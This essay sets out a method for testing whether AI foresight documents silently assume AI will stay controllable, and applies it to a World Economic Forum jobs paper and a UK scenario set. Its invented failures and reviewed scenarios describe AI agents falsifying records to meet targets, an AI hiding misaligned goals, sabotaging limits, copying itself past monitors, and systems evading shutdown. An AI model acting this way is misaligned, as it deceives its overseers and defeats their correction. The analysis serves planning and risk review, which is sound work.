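Duncan's title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog doesn't bark while someone steals a racehorse. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. Duncan points out that the dog could also have been asleep, drugged or busy with food, so the silence makes Holmes's conclusion probable at best. Duncan also reports Christopher Stephens's view that an absence becomes evidence when someone has looked for the missing thing. For a foresight document, this means searching the annexes and method chapter as well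 as the scenarios, and recording the search terms ("override", "shut down", "unintended" and so on).

The philosopher Timothy McGrew breaks the problem into three questions, which Milstead applies to early Christian texts in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018). If the event happened, how likely is the author to have noticed it? If he noticed it, how likely is he to have written it down? If he wrote it down, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three answers gives roughly the probability that we would have a record today if the event had happened. In Milstead's calculation, if each answer is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, that probability stays below 0.6, so the argument from silence is weak even though each step is fairly likely.

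These questions also work for foresight documents. If a document did not assume AI would stay controllable, would its authors have thought about AI that people can't correct? Would they have written about it? Would the passage have survived editing and appeared in the version the reader has?

The answers can go into Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. In the formula below, "premise" is short for "the document rests on the controllability premise":

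P(premise | silence) / P(no premise | silence) = [P(premise) / P(no premise)] × [P(silence | premise) / P(silence | no premise)]

The last fraction determines how strongly the silence counts as evidence. If a document is about equally likely to be silent whether or not it assumes AI will stay controllable, the fraction is close to 1 and the reader learns almost nothing from the silence.

The chance of silence can differ widely between documents, as two invented examples with invented numbers show. The first is a paper on office skills over the next two years. If it doesn't assume that AI will stay controllable, its authors might have a 0.5 chance of thinking about uncorrectable AI, a 0.25 chance of then writing about it, and a 0.8 chance of keeping the passage. The product is 0.10, so the chance of silence is 0.90. The second is a security scenario about AI beyond human level. If its advice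 would hold even when nobody could correct such a system, its authors have probably planned for that case and explained how. With chances of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.89 for the same three steps, the product is about 0.80, so the chance of silence is about 0.20.

| Invented document | Chance of silence if it rests on the premise | Chance of silence if it does not | Probability that it rests on the premise, starting from 0.5 |
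|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon skills paper | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Security scenario about AI beyond human level | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

For the skills paper, the fraction is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the silence is almost no evidence of an assumption. For the security scenario, it is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.82.

One objection is that nobody knows the real numbers. Lange doubted that historians could determine such probabilities empirically, and Duncan observes that Bayes' theorem can't produce numbers without numbers to put in. Milstead answers that a range from the weakest to the strongest defensible figures still gives an estimate. Trying a range here shows that the security result is sensitive to the figures chosen. If half of the security authors, instead of a fifth, would have stayed silent even without the premise, the estimate falls from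 0.82 to 0.64. The skills paper's silence barely changes the estimate whatever the starting point. For example, someone who began at 0.3 would end at 0.31.

Relying on someone else's summary weakens an argument from silence further. Milstead discusses a Victorian critic, Walter Cassels, who argued that the early bishop Papias did not know the Gospel of John because a later historian, Eusebius, never reports that Papias mentioned it. This argument works only if Papias would have noticed, recorded and transmitted the fact, and Eusebius would then have done the same, which makes six probabilities to multiply. Similarly, if a consultancy's summary of a workshop doesn't mention control, the participants may still have spent an hour on it.

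The silence is also evidence about the document, not about AI. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, argue that, under certain conditions, the lack of an argument for a claim can count against it. Many scenarios offer no argument that AI will stay controllable, but this doesn't show that it won't, because writers who never looked for an argument would have none to offer whether the claim was true or false.

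### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

A probability of 0.82 is a good reason to read the security scenario closely, but it doesn't show which of the scenario's conclusions would be wrong if control failed. A method RAND developed for the US Army is more useful for identifying those conclusions. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. They deliberately don't make the definition depend on whether the assertion is true, because people inside an organisation often regard its assumptions as facts.

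Two properties make an assumption worth attention:

- It is *load-bearing* if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly without it. The 1993 report calls such assumptions "important". The new term comes from Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*.
- It is *vulnerable* if a plausible event could make it fail within the planning time horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers.

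"Load-bearing" has a narrower meaning than "important". Dewar and colleagues found that an Army planning concept assumed American troops would fight alongside those of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for this, but its operations would not change if the troops fought alone in a given case, so the assumption was not load-bearing. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was load-bearing, because the concept would be in serious trouble if it were false.

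The controllability premise can be load-bearing or vulnerable without being both. A bank that plans to have AI agents run its payments for the next six months depends on their obedience, but the premise may not be very vulnerable if the agents are simple and the bank has used them for years. If a study of electricians' wages mentions superhuman AI in 2045, the premise is vulnerable, but the study doesn't depend on it. A planner should worry most when the premise is both load-bearing and vulnerable.

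The assumption that the long-range weapons would work was also implicit, since the Army documents never stated it. Dewar and colleagues admit that pointing out an implicit assumption is likely to be controversial, and they recommend a "weight-of-evidence" argument. The analyst goes through the documents and notes how the plan relies on the assumption, how the plan would suffer if the assumption were false, and whether the documents discuss what to do in that case. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army concept, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In retrospect, they thought only the implicit ones among the examples they list were arguably important.

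Planners don't always know they are making an assumption. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans, in late 2000, appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. When analysts pointed this out, the head of planning was surprised but agreed that it would be prudent to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had fully done so. Dewar also warns that people can forget assumptions they once stated, especially when a plan has succeeded and its assumptions have become part of the organisation's routine.

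Most of the evidence that the method works comes from cases like this one, reported by the people who developed it. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method effective, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. Unlike most readers of foresight documents, they could also interview the people who wrote the Army concept, and they worked with those writers to agree on the list of 23 assumptions.

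### The dependence test

To prepare for the failure of an assumption, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a fictitious but plausible world in which it has already failed. Planners then rethink their plans as though the failure were certain, even though it is only possible. The dependence test does this to somebody else's document, using an oversight failure:

1. **List the conclusions and recommendations.** Choose those that reflect a real choice. Dewar and colleagues learned more from "We will stress offensive operations" than from a promise to produce excellent soldiers, because no army would plan to produce bad ones. "Close the regional offices by 2035" is similarly worth testing, and "Use AI responsibly" is not.
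2. **Look up the most capable AI in the scenario.** The document record already has this. If the entry is "not stated", run the test twice, with the weakest and the strongest AI that the text allows.
3. **Write an oversight failure that such a system could cause.** Keep everything else in the scenario the same. The system must not have abilities that the document doesn't give it, and the people supervising it should be diligent, since otherwise better supervision would be enough to save the plan.
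4. **Ask whether each conclusion would still be good advice** to somebody who knew that the failure was coming. Mark it "survives", "needs changing" or "fails".
5. **For every conclusion that doesn't survive, search the document** for a statement of the premise, a reason to believe it, or a fallback. If there is none, the conclusion depends on an unstated premise.

The fourth step differs from the earlier check on recommendations, which was whether a measure would help against a misbehaving system. Much good advice would not help with that but is still worth following when AI misbehaves.

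The ministry's scenario on welfare in 2040 is an invented example. Its agents decide nearly all claims, work for a month at a time without supervision, and write their own case records. The inserted failure happens in 2038, when the agents start closing difficult claims unread to keep the queue short and record each one as withdrawn by the claimant. Auditors study the records and find nothing wrong. When a court case exposes the problem, the ministry changes the agents' targets, but they keep closing claims under a different code. Staff need eight months to take them out of service.

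| Recommendation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move the 30,000 caseworkers to other duties by 2035 | Fails | Nobody can take over the claims for eight months |
| Judge the service by its waiting times | Fails | Closing claims unread makes waiting times look excellent |
| Run every region on one shared platform | Needs changing | One fault reaches every claimant at once |
| Simplify the rules for housing benefit | Survives | People can apply simple rules more easily too |
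| Raise payments in line with rents | Survives | It makes no difference who decides the claims |

Unsurprisingly, the advice about caseworkers fails if AI doesn't stay controllable. The problem with the advice about waiting times is easier to miss because that advice doesn't mention AI, but it would lead the ministry to reward what the agents are doing wrong. The last two recommendations still hold, so it would be inaccurate to report that the whole document depends on AI staying controllable.

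Suppose one recommendation in the skills paper is to teach apprentice accountants to use AI tools. The tools prepare one set of accounts at a time, and a senior accountant checks each set against the bank statements. A tool might hide a mistake in its notes, but the senior accountant could still check the bank statements. Even if the firm had to stop using the tool for a month, the training would still be worthwhile. The paper's silence about control is therefore harmless, at least for this recommendation.

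The third step limits the failure to what the document's own AI could do, because any plan will fail if the reader invents a bad enough disaster. Dewar admits that a meteorite could ruin the romantic dinner planned in his running example. It also helps to look for the mildest failure that would overturn each conclusion. If a two-week failure would make the advice about caseworkers wrong, the advice depends on quick correction, but the ministry is taking a much smaller risk if only a permanent failure would make it wrong.

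A conclusion that fails the test may still be good advice. The test treats losing control of AI as certain, and the ministry might reasonably decide that this is unlikely enough to accept the risk, but only if it knows the risk exists.

### A precedent from climate scenarios

*Dangerous assumptions* (Pielke, Wigley and Green, 2008) carried out a similar test on climate scenarios, and its result can now be compared with years of later data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used reference scenarios of future emissions without any climate policy. The gap between those emissions and the amount a climate target allows was the reduction left for policy. The paper argued that the scenarios already contained most of the necessary reductions.

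Emissions scenarios multiply four factors:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

Better technology can reduce the last two. Pielke and colleagues recalculated the scenarios with technology frozen at its 1990 level, so that neither would fall. The difference between the frozen version and the original is the improvement the scenario assumes will happen without climate policy. In the median scenario, holding carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million would take cumulative reductions of 2,011 gigatonnes of carbon by 2100. The scenario already assumed 77% of this, leaving 23% for policy. Across all the scenarios, the assumed share ranged from 57% to 96%.

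Freezing technology and inserting an oversight failure both test how much a conclusion changes when the analyst removes something the scenarios rely on. Freezing technology gives a numerical result here because the scenarios are quantitative, whereas a test on a narrative about welfare can only give a rough result, such as "survives" or "fails".

One chapter of the IPCC's 2007 assessment did briefly discuss the built-in reductions, but according to Pielke and colleagues, its Summary for Policymakers did not. McGrew's third question applies here because the chapter's authors noticed the point and wrote it down, but it did not reach the pages that ministers were most likely to read. In an interview, Scitizen's *Are the IPCC Scenarios "Unreachable"?* (2008), Pielke said that the chapter's authors had at least been aware of the reductions, and that only the IPCC could explain why the summary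 left them out. He treated what the scenarios depended on and why nobody had told policymakers as separate questions.

*Nature*, which published the commentary by Pielke and colleagues, also printed replies, some of them about whether the assumption was reasonable. Edenhofer, Hare and colleagues thought it very unlikely that technology would stand still. Energy use per unit of GDP had fallen by 1.1% a year for three decades, faster than the 0.6% that three quarters of the scenarios assumed. This is a good defence of the assumption, but it doesn't show that the scenarios could do without it.

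Joseph Romm questioned whether Pielke and colleagues had identified the assumption correctly. He replied that the IPCC had made clear that the scenarios could include policies on energy efficiency and cleaner energy, so long as they were not strictly climate policies. If so, governments would cause some of the improvement that Pielke and colleagues called spontaneous. Grist's *A decarbonization story part 1* objects that Pielke defined decarbonisation differently from the IPCC. Objections like these can defeat a finding. If the ministry's document defined "agents" as software that needs a caseworker's signature for every decision, the inserted failure would involve a system the document doesn't describe.

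In another reply, Richels, Tol and Yohe said that experts knew about the optimistic baselines but the public probably did not. People who write AI scenarios might likewise say that everyone in the field knows the scenarios take control for granted. That may be true, but a minister who reads the document is outside the field and may not know it.

Later data showed that the finding settled little about the future. Pielke and colleagues had noted that energy use per unit of GDP and carbon dioxide per unit of energy both rose between 2000 and 2005, when the scenarios mostly had them falling. *Dangerous Assumptions Revisited* (2018) repeated this kind of comparison with emissions since 2005. Decarbonisation was not far behind the rate in RCP 4.5, a scenario that includes climate policy, which suggests that the task may be less difficult than the earlier work had implied. *IPCC baseline scenarios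 have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020), which Pielke co-wrote, reported the errors its title describes. Pielke and colleagues could be right in their 2008 commentary that the conclusions depended heavily on assumed improvements, even if they were too pessimistic about those improvements. Similarly, showing that a document depends on AI staying controllable doesn't show that AI will become uncontrollable.

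### Judging a document by its date

Christopher Field replied to Pielke and colleagues in *Energy assumptions were reasonable at the time, but not now* (2008). He agreed that nearly all the scenarios assumed energy use per unit of GDP would fall steadily, but he considered the assumption neither hidden nor unreasonable. The scenarios dated from 2000, and energy use per unit of GDP had fallen steadily for decades before that, though the trend broke afterwards.

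The same standard should apply to AI scenarios. Authors who stopped gathering evidence in 2023 could not have known about the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and a reader shouldn't blame them for leaving out incidents like it. But they could have known the arguments about misalignment, which had been published years earlier. The date matters for judging the authors, but it doesn't change what their advice depends on. If the ministry follows a 2023 recommendation today, it needs to know that the recommendation would fail if AI can't be controlled.

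An assumption can also become safer after someone has pointed it out. In 1987, RAND found that proposed Army doctrine implicitly assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. Dewar says the assumption was reasonable but not certain at the time, and later became more secure. The finding was still useful, because the Army changed the doctrine to address the importance of keeping the lead.

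How people use a document can change over time too. O'Neill and Nakicenovic (2008) write that published scenarios serve many purposes beyond the process that produced them. For example, Pielke and colleagues report climate scientists' argument that outdated IPCC scenarios did little harm in climate models, because the set covered a wide range of possible emissions. But the details mattered a great deal for decisions about how to cut emissions. Likewise, an AI scenario written to start a discussion among school pupils may have no conclusions that depend on AI staying controllable until a ministry uses it to plan staffing. The finding should then be about the ministry's use of the scenario, for which the original authors are not responsible.

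### Wording the finding

The dependence test shows what a conclusion needs in order to be right. It doesn't show what the authors believed. Dewar and colleagues divide implicit assumptions into those that planners haven't recognised and those that they have suppressed. Their example of a suppressed one is that the United States would still have a separate Army in 15 years, which the Army's own planners could hardly have failed to think of. From the published text alone, an outsider usually can't tell which kind a document contains. "Depends on" is accurate in both cases, so it should be the default wording:

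| What the reader found | How to word it |
|---|---|
| A conclusion fails, and the document never mentions control | "The advice to move caseworkers by 2035 depends on the agents staying correctable, which the document does not state." |
| A conclusion fails, and the document states the premise | "The advice depends on the agents staying correctable. The authors state this and give the manual override as their reason." |
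| The result changes with how capable the AI is, and the document doesn't say | "The advice depends on control if the agents work unsupervised. The document does not say whether they do." |
| Every conclusion survives | "None of the conclusions tested depends on control." |
| The authors have explained what they thought | "The authors expected suppliers to solve the problem, according to their workshop notes." |

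Saying that the authors "assume", "overlook" or "ignore" something is a claim about what they thought, so it needs evidence of the kind in the last row, such as an interview, a background paper, an earlier draft or a talk. "The document assumes control" is acceptable shorthand once the test has shown the dependence, but it's safer to avoid it in a published review because authors may read it as an accusation.

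Each finding should name the recommendation, the scenario it comes from, the AI's capability and the failure the reader inserted, so that others can repeat the test and disagree with a particular step. If the authors are still available, it is worth sending them the finding before publishing it. They may point to an annex the reader missed, or they may agree, as the head of planning at the manufacturing company did.

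## Two documents read from start to finish

A hurried reader could conclude that the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) takes control of AI for granted, because its scenarios are about jobs and skills. Another could conclude that it has dealt with the subject, because it mentions risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and companies whose AI agents work almost unsupervised. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the Government Office for Science, looks easier to judge because one of its scenarios has an AI system that hides its goals from the people who run it, but the other four scenarios need more careful reading.

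### The Forum's record sheet

The jobs paper is the second in a series that began with the Forum's paper on geopolitics and technology adoption. It builds four scenarios from two axes. The first is AI advancement, or how fast and how far AI's capabilities and autonomy progress, which is either exponential or incremental. The second is workforce readiness, or whether workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy, which is either widespread or limited. Exponential progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if workers are ready and "The Age of Displacement" if they are not. Incremental progress leads to "Co-Pilot Economy" and "Stalled Progress", respectively.

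| Question | Answer | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Evidence to about November 2025, published 7 January 2026 | The latest dated source is a consumer survey from November 2025; the survey of executives is from 2024 |
| Horizon | 2030 | "Four futures for jobs in 2030" |
| Audience | Business leaders | "How businesses can prepare today for any scenario" |
| Scope note on control | None | The introduction sets out the two axes and excludes nothing |
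| Most capable AI | Below AGI, but able to run whole processes | "autonomous end-to-end coordination become standard" |
| What varies | AI advancement and workforce readiness | "Combining these two vectors generates four plausible futures" |
| AI that departs from its instructions | No clear case | The nearest is "weakening control over AI agents" |
| Highest of the five steps | Probably 4 | The same passage |
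| Controllability premise stated? | No | No such statement anywhere, including the final chapter |
| Do conclusions depend on it? | The largest productivity gains do; the nine strategies do in part | See the dependence test below |

Neither axis is about whether AI does what companies want. Workforce readiness comes closest, because a company with no skilled staff has nobody to supervise its agents. The World Economic Forum lists a shortage of people for "oversight functions" among the top risks of "The Age of Displacement". The scenarios vary how many people can supervise AI, but not whether supervision works when there are enough supervisors.

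The paper also has eight indicators, with arrows to show which way each might move by 2030 in each scenario:

| Indicator | Baseline |
|---|---|
| AI capability (average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test with text and images) | 84.2 |
| AI literacy and related skills | No standard measure |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 1.5% |
| Unemployment rate | 5% |
| Consumer confidence index | 48.8 |
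| Businesses scaling agentic AI | 23% |
| Hourly earnings of the top tenth of earners relative to the bottom tenth | 16.8 |
| Quarterly operating margin of S&P 500 companies | 12.6% |

None of the eight indicators would directly show a loss of control. A company counts towards the 23% whether its agents follow instructions or ignore them. The MMMU score measures how well models answer questions, not how they behave when doing a job. It also has a maximum of 100, which leaves little room to show exponential progress. Profit margins and productivity would fall if agents misbehaved badly enough, but they also fall for many other reasons. An indicator of control might be how often staff have to override an agent, or how long it takes to replace one.

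The survey in the paper has the same gap. The World Economic Forum reports the views of more than 10,000 executives on eight possible effects of AI, including lost jobs (54% expect many), higher profit margins (45%) and higher wages (12%). None of the eight concerns whether AI systems will follow instructions. The executives answered in 2024, when few companies had AI agents.

### Passages that complicate a quick verdict

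Taken alone, the paper's axes and indicators suggest that it assumes AI will stay controllable, but seven passages in the scenarios and the chapter on business risks make that less certain. The third column places each passage on the five-step scale, which runs from AI that acts only when prompted to AI that works against its supervisors.

| Passage | Scenario | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns "from a tool into a core economic actor" | Supercharged Progress | 2 | Workers oversee the agents, which do their jobs |
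| "looming AGI risks" | Supercharged Progress | Unclear | The text doesn't describe the risks |
| "weakening control over AI agents" | Supercharged Progress | Probably 4 | People can't keep up with complexity and capability |
| Some businesses leave decisions to agents "with limited to no oversight" | The Age of Displacement | 3 | The businesses choose to hand over the decisions |
| Governments struggle with "the question of democratic oversight" | The Age of Displacement | 3 or 4 | It depends on whether they could take the decisions back |
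| "cognitive manipulation" | The Age of Displacement | Unclear | The text doesn't say who manipulates whom |
| Over-reliance on AI "reduces human judgement" | Co-Pilot Economy | 3 | People stop checking |

The phrase "core economic actor" could equally describe a system that does only what its operator wants, so it doesn't rule out the tool view, even though it sounds like a rejection of it. In the same scenario, workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", a term that suggests staff who follow orders, so the right entry is "obedient actor".

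The businesses that leave decisions to agents are harder to place, but step three fits them better than step four, where people try to supervise and fail. The World Economic Forum attributes their choice to talent shortages, so some of them may want to supervise their agents but be unable to hire anyone who can. A careful company in that position could still keep the decision with a manager, even if it took longer, so the harm comes from handing over decisions that nobody will check.

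"Weakening control" is the most important of the seven passages. The Forum lists it as a top risk of "Supercharged Progress", along with rapid obsolescence and a "winner-takes-all" dynamic. The stated cause is that AI's complexity and capabilities outpace "the capacity of businesses and governments to adapt". In this scenario the workforce is ready for AI, so a lack of skills can't explain the weakening and more training won't solve it. The passage therefore probably belongs at step four.

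The passage also has a milder reading. The full phrase covers control over "AI agents, autonomous systems and multiplying proprietary models", and a company can lose track of its models as it can of its software licences. Better records would fix that, which would put the passage at step three. The narrative doesn't show which reading is right, because nobody in it tries to correct an agent and fails. The risk appears only in the later chapter, as half of one bullet point.

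The phrase "AGI risks" is even less informative. It appears in a sentence about how these risks weigh on the long-term economic outlook and investor confidence. It could refer to AI that escapes control, mass unemployment, or a war over who builds AGI first. The entry for cause is therefore "not stated", and the phrase can't count as evidence that the document covers loss of control.

### The dependence test on the Forum paper

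The dependence test inserts an oversight failure into a scenario and checks which conclusions are still good advice. "Supercharged Progress" has capable agents and skilled supervisors, so it is the best scenario to start with. In the invented failure, manufacturers reward their purchasing agents for punctual deliveries, and in 2029 the agents start recording late deliveries as received. Supervisors investigate every discrepancy the agents report, but the agents report few because each one lowers their score. When factories run out of parts, the manufacturers change the targets, and the agents find another way to hide the delays. Replacing the agents takes six months because most of the people who used to do purchasing have left.

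A manufacturer in this position would not get the productivity gains that the scenario describes, though its records would look excellent until production stopped. But the World Economic Forum also describes global economic growth close to double digits, and many companies' agents would have to fail at about the same time to change that. This is less likely in "Supercharged Progress", where open-source models compete with the leading ones, than in "The Age of Displacement", where a handful of "state-like companies" control the models that everyone else uses. There, one fault could reach much of the economy, and fewer people would have the skills to take over.

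The slower scenarios depend much less on control. In "Co-Pilot Economy", people remain in "core loops and decision-making roles", so a buyer could call the supplier and find out that the parts had never left. The gains would shrink, but most would remain. In "Stalled Progress", most companies use AI only for narrow tasks and gain little from it, so they would not lose much if control failed.

The nine strategies are a stricter test of the paper because the World Economic Forum calls them potential "no-regret" moves for any scenario. These are the results if a company follows each one and its agents then behave like the purchasing agents:

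| Strategy | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start small, build fast, scale what works | Needs changing | A small trial may look successful because the agents hide the delays |
| Align technology and talent strategies | Survives | Staff still need to understand the technology |
| Invest in human–AI collaboration and agentic workflows | Needs changing | Collaboration helps, but more agentic workflows mean more to replace |
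| Invest in data governance and infrastructure | Survives | Reliable records are worth more when agents falsify some of them |
| Anticipate talent needs and future-proof value chains | Needs changing | A forecast that trusts the agents will leave too few human buyers |
| Strengthen organisational culture and trust in emerging technologies | Needs changing | Staff who trust the agents may take longer to suspect them |
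| Prepare for different implications across occupations, tasks and markets | Survives | Effects will differ whether or not agents obey |
| Design multi-generational workflows | Survives | Older staff may remember how to buy parts without agents |
| Leverage strategic partnerships | Survives | A partner may notice the missing deliveries first |

Five strategies survive, four need changing and none fails. That is better than one would expect from the axes, but some strategies survive only because they commit a company to so little, such as aligning technology and talent strategies, which almost no company would decide against. The advice for individual scenarios is more specific, and some of it fails. For "Supercharged Progress", the Forum suggests redesigning business models around "agentic networks, high-autonomy processes", but the purchasing agents would ruin a company that had done this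 thoroughly.

The last step of the test is to look for a fallback. The World Economic Forum offers one, but for a different scenario from the one with the "weakening control" risk. For "The Age of Displacement", it advises companies to create human roles and decision-making procedures that "ensure oversight and control over critical processes", and to use several AI tools and providers to avoid depending on one. For "Supercharged Progress", the closest equivalents are investing in "AI governance leadership" and involving workers and governments when deploying AI. The nine strategies also leave out the advice on oversight and control. In the final chapter, the Forum recommends ethical guardrails, transparency and investment in human judgement and core skills, all of which might help, but it doesn't recommend being able to switch the agents off and carry on without them.

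A company that read only the executive summary would see even less of this. The summary says agents bring "new risks" in "The Age of Displacement" and governance struggles to keep up in "Supercharged Progress". It doesn't mention the weakening of control, the unsupervised agents or the fallback.

### The concealed goals in "Take-Off"

The UK scenario set needs a shorter reading because its axes and scores are already on record.

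| Question | Answer | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Evidence to May 2026, published 15 June 2026 | The last date on which the authors consulted a source is 27 May |
| Horizon | 2030, with outlooks to 2040 | "outcomes become significantly more uncertain over this time horizon" |
| Audience | Policymakers | "specialist and non specialist policymakers" |
| Scope note on control | Control is in scope; new UK policies and likelihoods are not | "Will AI remain controllable, and act as intended" |
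| Most capable AI | Better than experts at nearly everything | "outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks" |
| AI that departs from its instructions | Yes, in at least three scenarios | "covertly sabotages developments that could limit its autonomy" |
| Highest of the five steps | 5, in two scenarios | "evaded shutdown"; "conceals its misalignment through skilful deception" |
| Controllability premise stated? | The set treats control as an open question | The lowest security score includes AI that evades human control |
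| Do conclusions depend on it? | Not if departments use the whole set | "Stress test your plan against each scenario" |

In "Take-Off", AI that automates AI research triggers a rapid series of improvements, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at almost every cognitive task. During training, the most capable system acquired goals that nobody intended, to resist human control and gain influence, and its operators didn't notice. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people dismiss safety concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure.

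The Government Office for Science also describes how little the people around the system know about what it is doing. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to escape its monitors by copying itself to an outside server. Other incidents look isolated or spurious, and each fix appears to work. The system's reasoning has become too opaque to verify. People still sign off the most important decisions, but they struggle to understand the system's recommendations and almost always approve them.

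This scenario is at step five because the system deceives its supervisors and sabotages work that might restrict it. The approvals alone would put it at step three or four, since people have stopped questioning advice they can barely follow. The two problems make each other worse, because the system gains more freedom to pursue its own goals every time somebody approves a recommendation without understanding it.

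"Take-Off" also shows why few errors and high productivity don't prove that people are in control. The Government Office for Science describes errors as exceptionally rare and economic growth as close to that of the post-war boom. The system does its work very well but is misaligned. Someone using only the Forum's eight indicators would see high capability, widespread agents and rising productivity, and would have no reason to worry about control.

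The Government Office for Science's outlook to 2040 is less consistent. It suggests in one paragraph that growth could reach unprecedented levels as AI speeds up innovation, and warns in a later one that AI systems could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, which might threaten human existence. The growth in the first paragraph depends on the misaligned system continuing to do useful work, a condition the paragraph doesn't mention. The outlook is short, so a careful reader will notice the conflict, but an economist who copied only the growth paragraph would also adopt its assumption that AI will stay controllable.

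### Whether the other four scenarios assume control

"Open Frontier" plainly doesn't. Its rogue AI systems evade shutdown, so it also reaches step five.

Applying step two to "Slow Burn" shows that control mostly holds because companies give AI limited access and autonomy. The Government Office for Science doesn't attribute this to better alignment, and it mentions that investment cuts have held back safety research. The scenario therefore relies on the correction part of the controllability premise. Agents still surprise their operators, but people check on them regularly and the damage is small.

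The two middle scenarios rely more on alignment. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents have led to better safety techniques and shared standards among allies. Developers can partly verify how AI systems reason, and the systems generally act as intended. "Transformation Economy" has similar technical progress, but people override AI less and less, which puts it at step three. AI is controllable in both scenarios, but the office states this and explains how it came about, so the entry for each is "stated", along with the reason.

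In an annex, the Government Office for Science lists what it assumes in the scenarios with high adoption and many lost jobs. The list includes AI that is much cheaper than human workers, regulation that doesn't prevent its use, and continued British access to foreign models. It rightly leaves out AI that stays controllable, because high adoption only requires people to believe that they are in control. "Take-Off" has both high adoption and a system that nobody controls, so the omission isn't an unstated premise.

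The office doesn't recommend particular policies, so the dependence test has to apply to the ways it suggests using the scenarios. A department that tests a policy against all five scenarios will encounter uncontrolled AI in two of them. Another exercise is backcasting, in which a department picks a future it wants and works out the steps that lead there. A department that chose "Augmented Growth" would be planning for a future where AI generally obeys, and its plan would fail unless one of its steps was to make AI obey. A third exercise tests plans against shocks. In one of the Government Office for Science report's examples, safety checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses, and testing a plan against that shock is very close to applying the dependence test.

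### Harm without dramatic gains in capability

Among its key findings, the Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". It lists four sources: AI-enabled cyberattacks, scientific capabilities that also have harmful uses, AI systems operating outside human control, and human dependence on AI. If AI systems could cause significant harm outside human control without dramatic improvements, authors can't leave out control just because they expect slow progress. This matters for scenario sets like the one from the Centre for Future Generations, which removed slow futures with unsolved alignment because alignment was considered less critical there.

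The evidence for the finding is respectable but limited. In "Open Frontier", AI escapes control at the lowest capability score, which illustrates the finding. But the same team wrote both, so the scenario can't confirm the finding. Even the lowest score means AI that is substantially more capable than in 2026, so "without dramatic improvements" doesn't mean "with today's AI". In "Open Frontier", for example, AI at that score can run cyberattacks that last for weeks.

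The evidence annex is also milder than the finding. The Government Office for Science writes there that misalignment "may be manageable" while AI is at human level, but that the challenge becomes critical if AI surpasses human intelligence. The annex and the finding are compatible if a manageable problem can still do significant harm.

The best outside evidence came a month after publication, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident supports the modest version of the finding, that uncontrolled AI can cause significant harm before it becomes superhuman, but it doesn't show how likely such harm is.

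An official who read only Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news article for civil servants, would probably conclude that people lose control only of superhuman AI. The article quotes the passage about concealed goals in "Take-Off", but its account of "Open Frontier" mentions widespread malicious use and leaves out the systems that evade shutdown. The journalist followed the office's own summary of that scenario, which also omits them.

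### What a keyword search would find

Searching for a few terms takes minutes, while reading both documents takes a day or so. These are the results for five of the most obvious terms:

| Search term | Forum paper | UK report |
|---|---|---|
| "loss of control" | Nothing | Nothing in the chapters or annexes, though "lose control" appears |
| "misalign" | Nothing | "Open Frontier", "Take-Off" and the evidence annex |
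| "align" | Matching talent strategy to technology or AI strategy | AI alignment, but also allies who agree on standards |
| "safety" | Mostly social safety nets | Mostly the safety of AI |
| "oversight" | Agents without supervision, but also new jobs for people | A system that evades its monitors, but also new jobs for people |

A reviewer who searches the World Economic Forum paper for technical terms such as "misalign" could wrongly conclude that the Forum never thought about control, because the paper discusses it in the ordinary language of business risk. A hurried reviewer who searches for "oversight" and "control" might make the opposite mistake, finding the warnings and the fallback and recording that the paper covers the subject. Neither search shows that the largest productivity gains depend on agents that people can correct.

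A reviewer who searched the UK report only for "loss of control" would conclude that it doesn't address the subject, even though it describes a deceptive, power-seeking AI. Searching for "misalign" would find that AI but miss the slow erosion of human influence in "Transformation Economy", which the Government Office for Science describes without using any of the five terms. Searches are useful for finding passages to read, but a reviewer has to read a document to classify it.

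### The two verdicts

The verdict on the World Economic Forum paper is that the productivity gains in its two scenarios with exponential AI progress depend on people being able to correct AI agents. The paper does not state this, although it lists weakening control as a risk. Its nine strategies depend much less on that ability, and none would fail outright without it.

A defender of the paper could reply that it never promises those gains. The World Economic Forum supposes that AI makes companies far more productive, then explores what happens to jobs, so working agents are part of the supposition, just as a drought scenario supposes that it doesn't rain. The paper also lists the risk to control, in the very scenario where a lack of skills can't explain it, which is a good reason not to write that the World Economic Forum overlooked control. But while readers of a drought scenario know that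 it supposes dry weather, a chief strategy officer who reads about soaring productivity may not realise that it requires agents that accept correction. The paper could fix this with one sentence linking the risk to the gains.

The UK report's scenario set does not assume that AI will stay controllable, because the level of control differs between scenarios and AI systems evade it in two of them. AI is mostly controllable in the other three, but the report states this and gives reasons.

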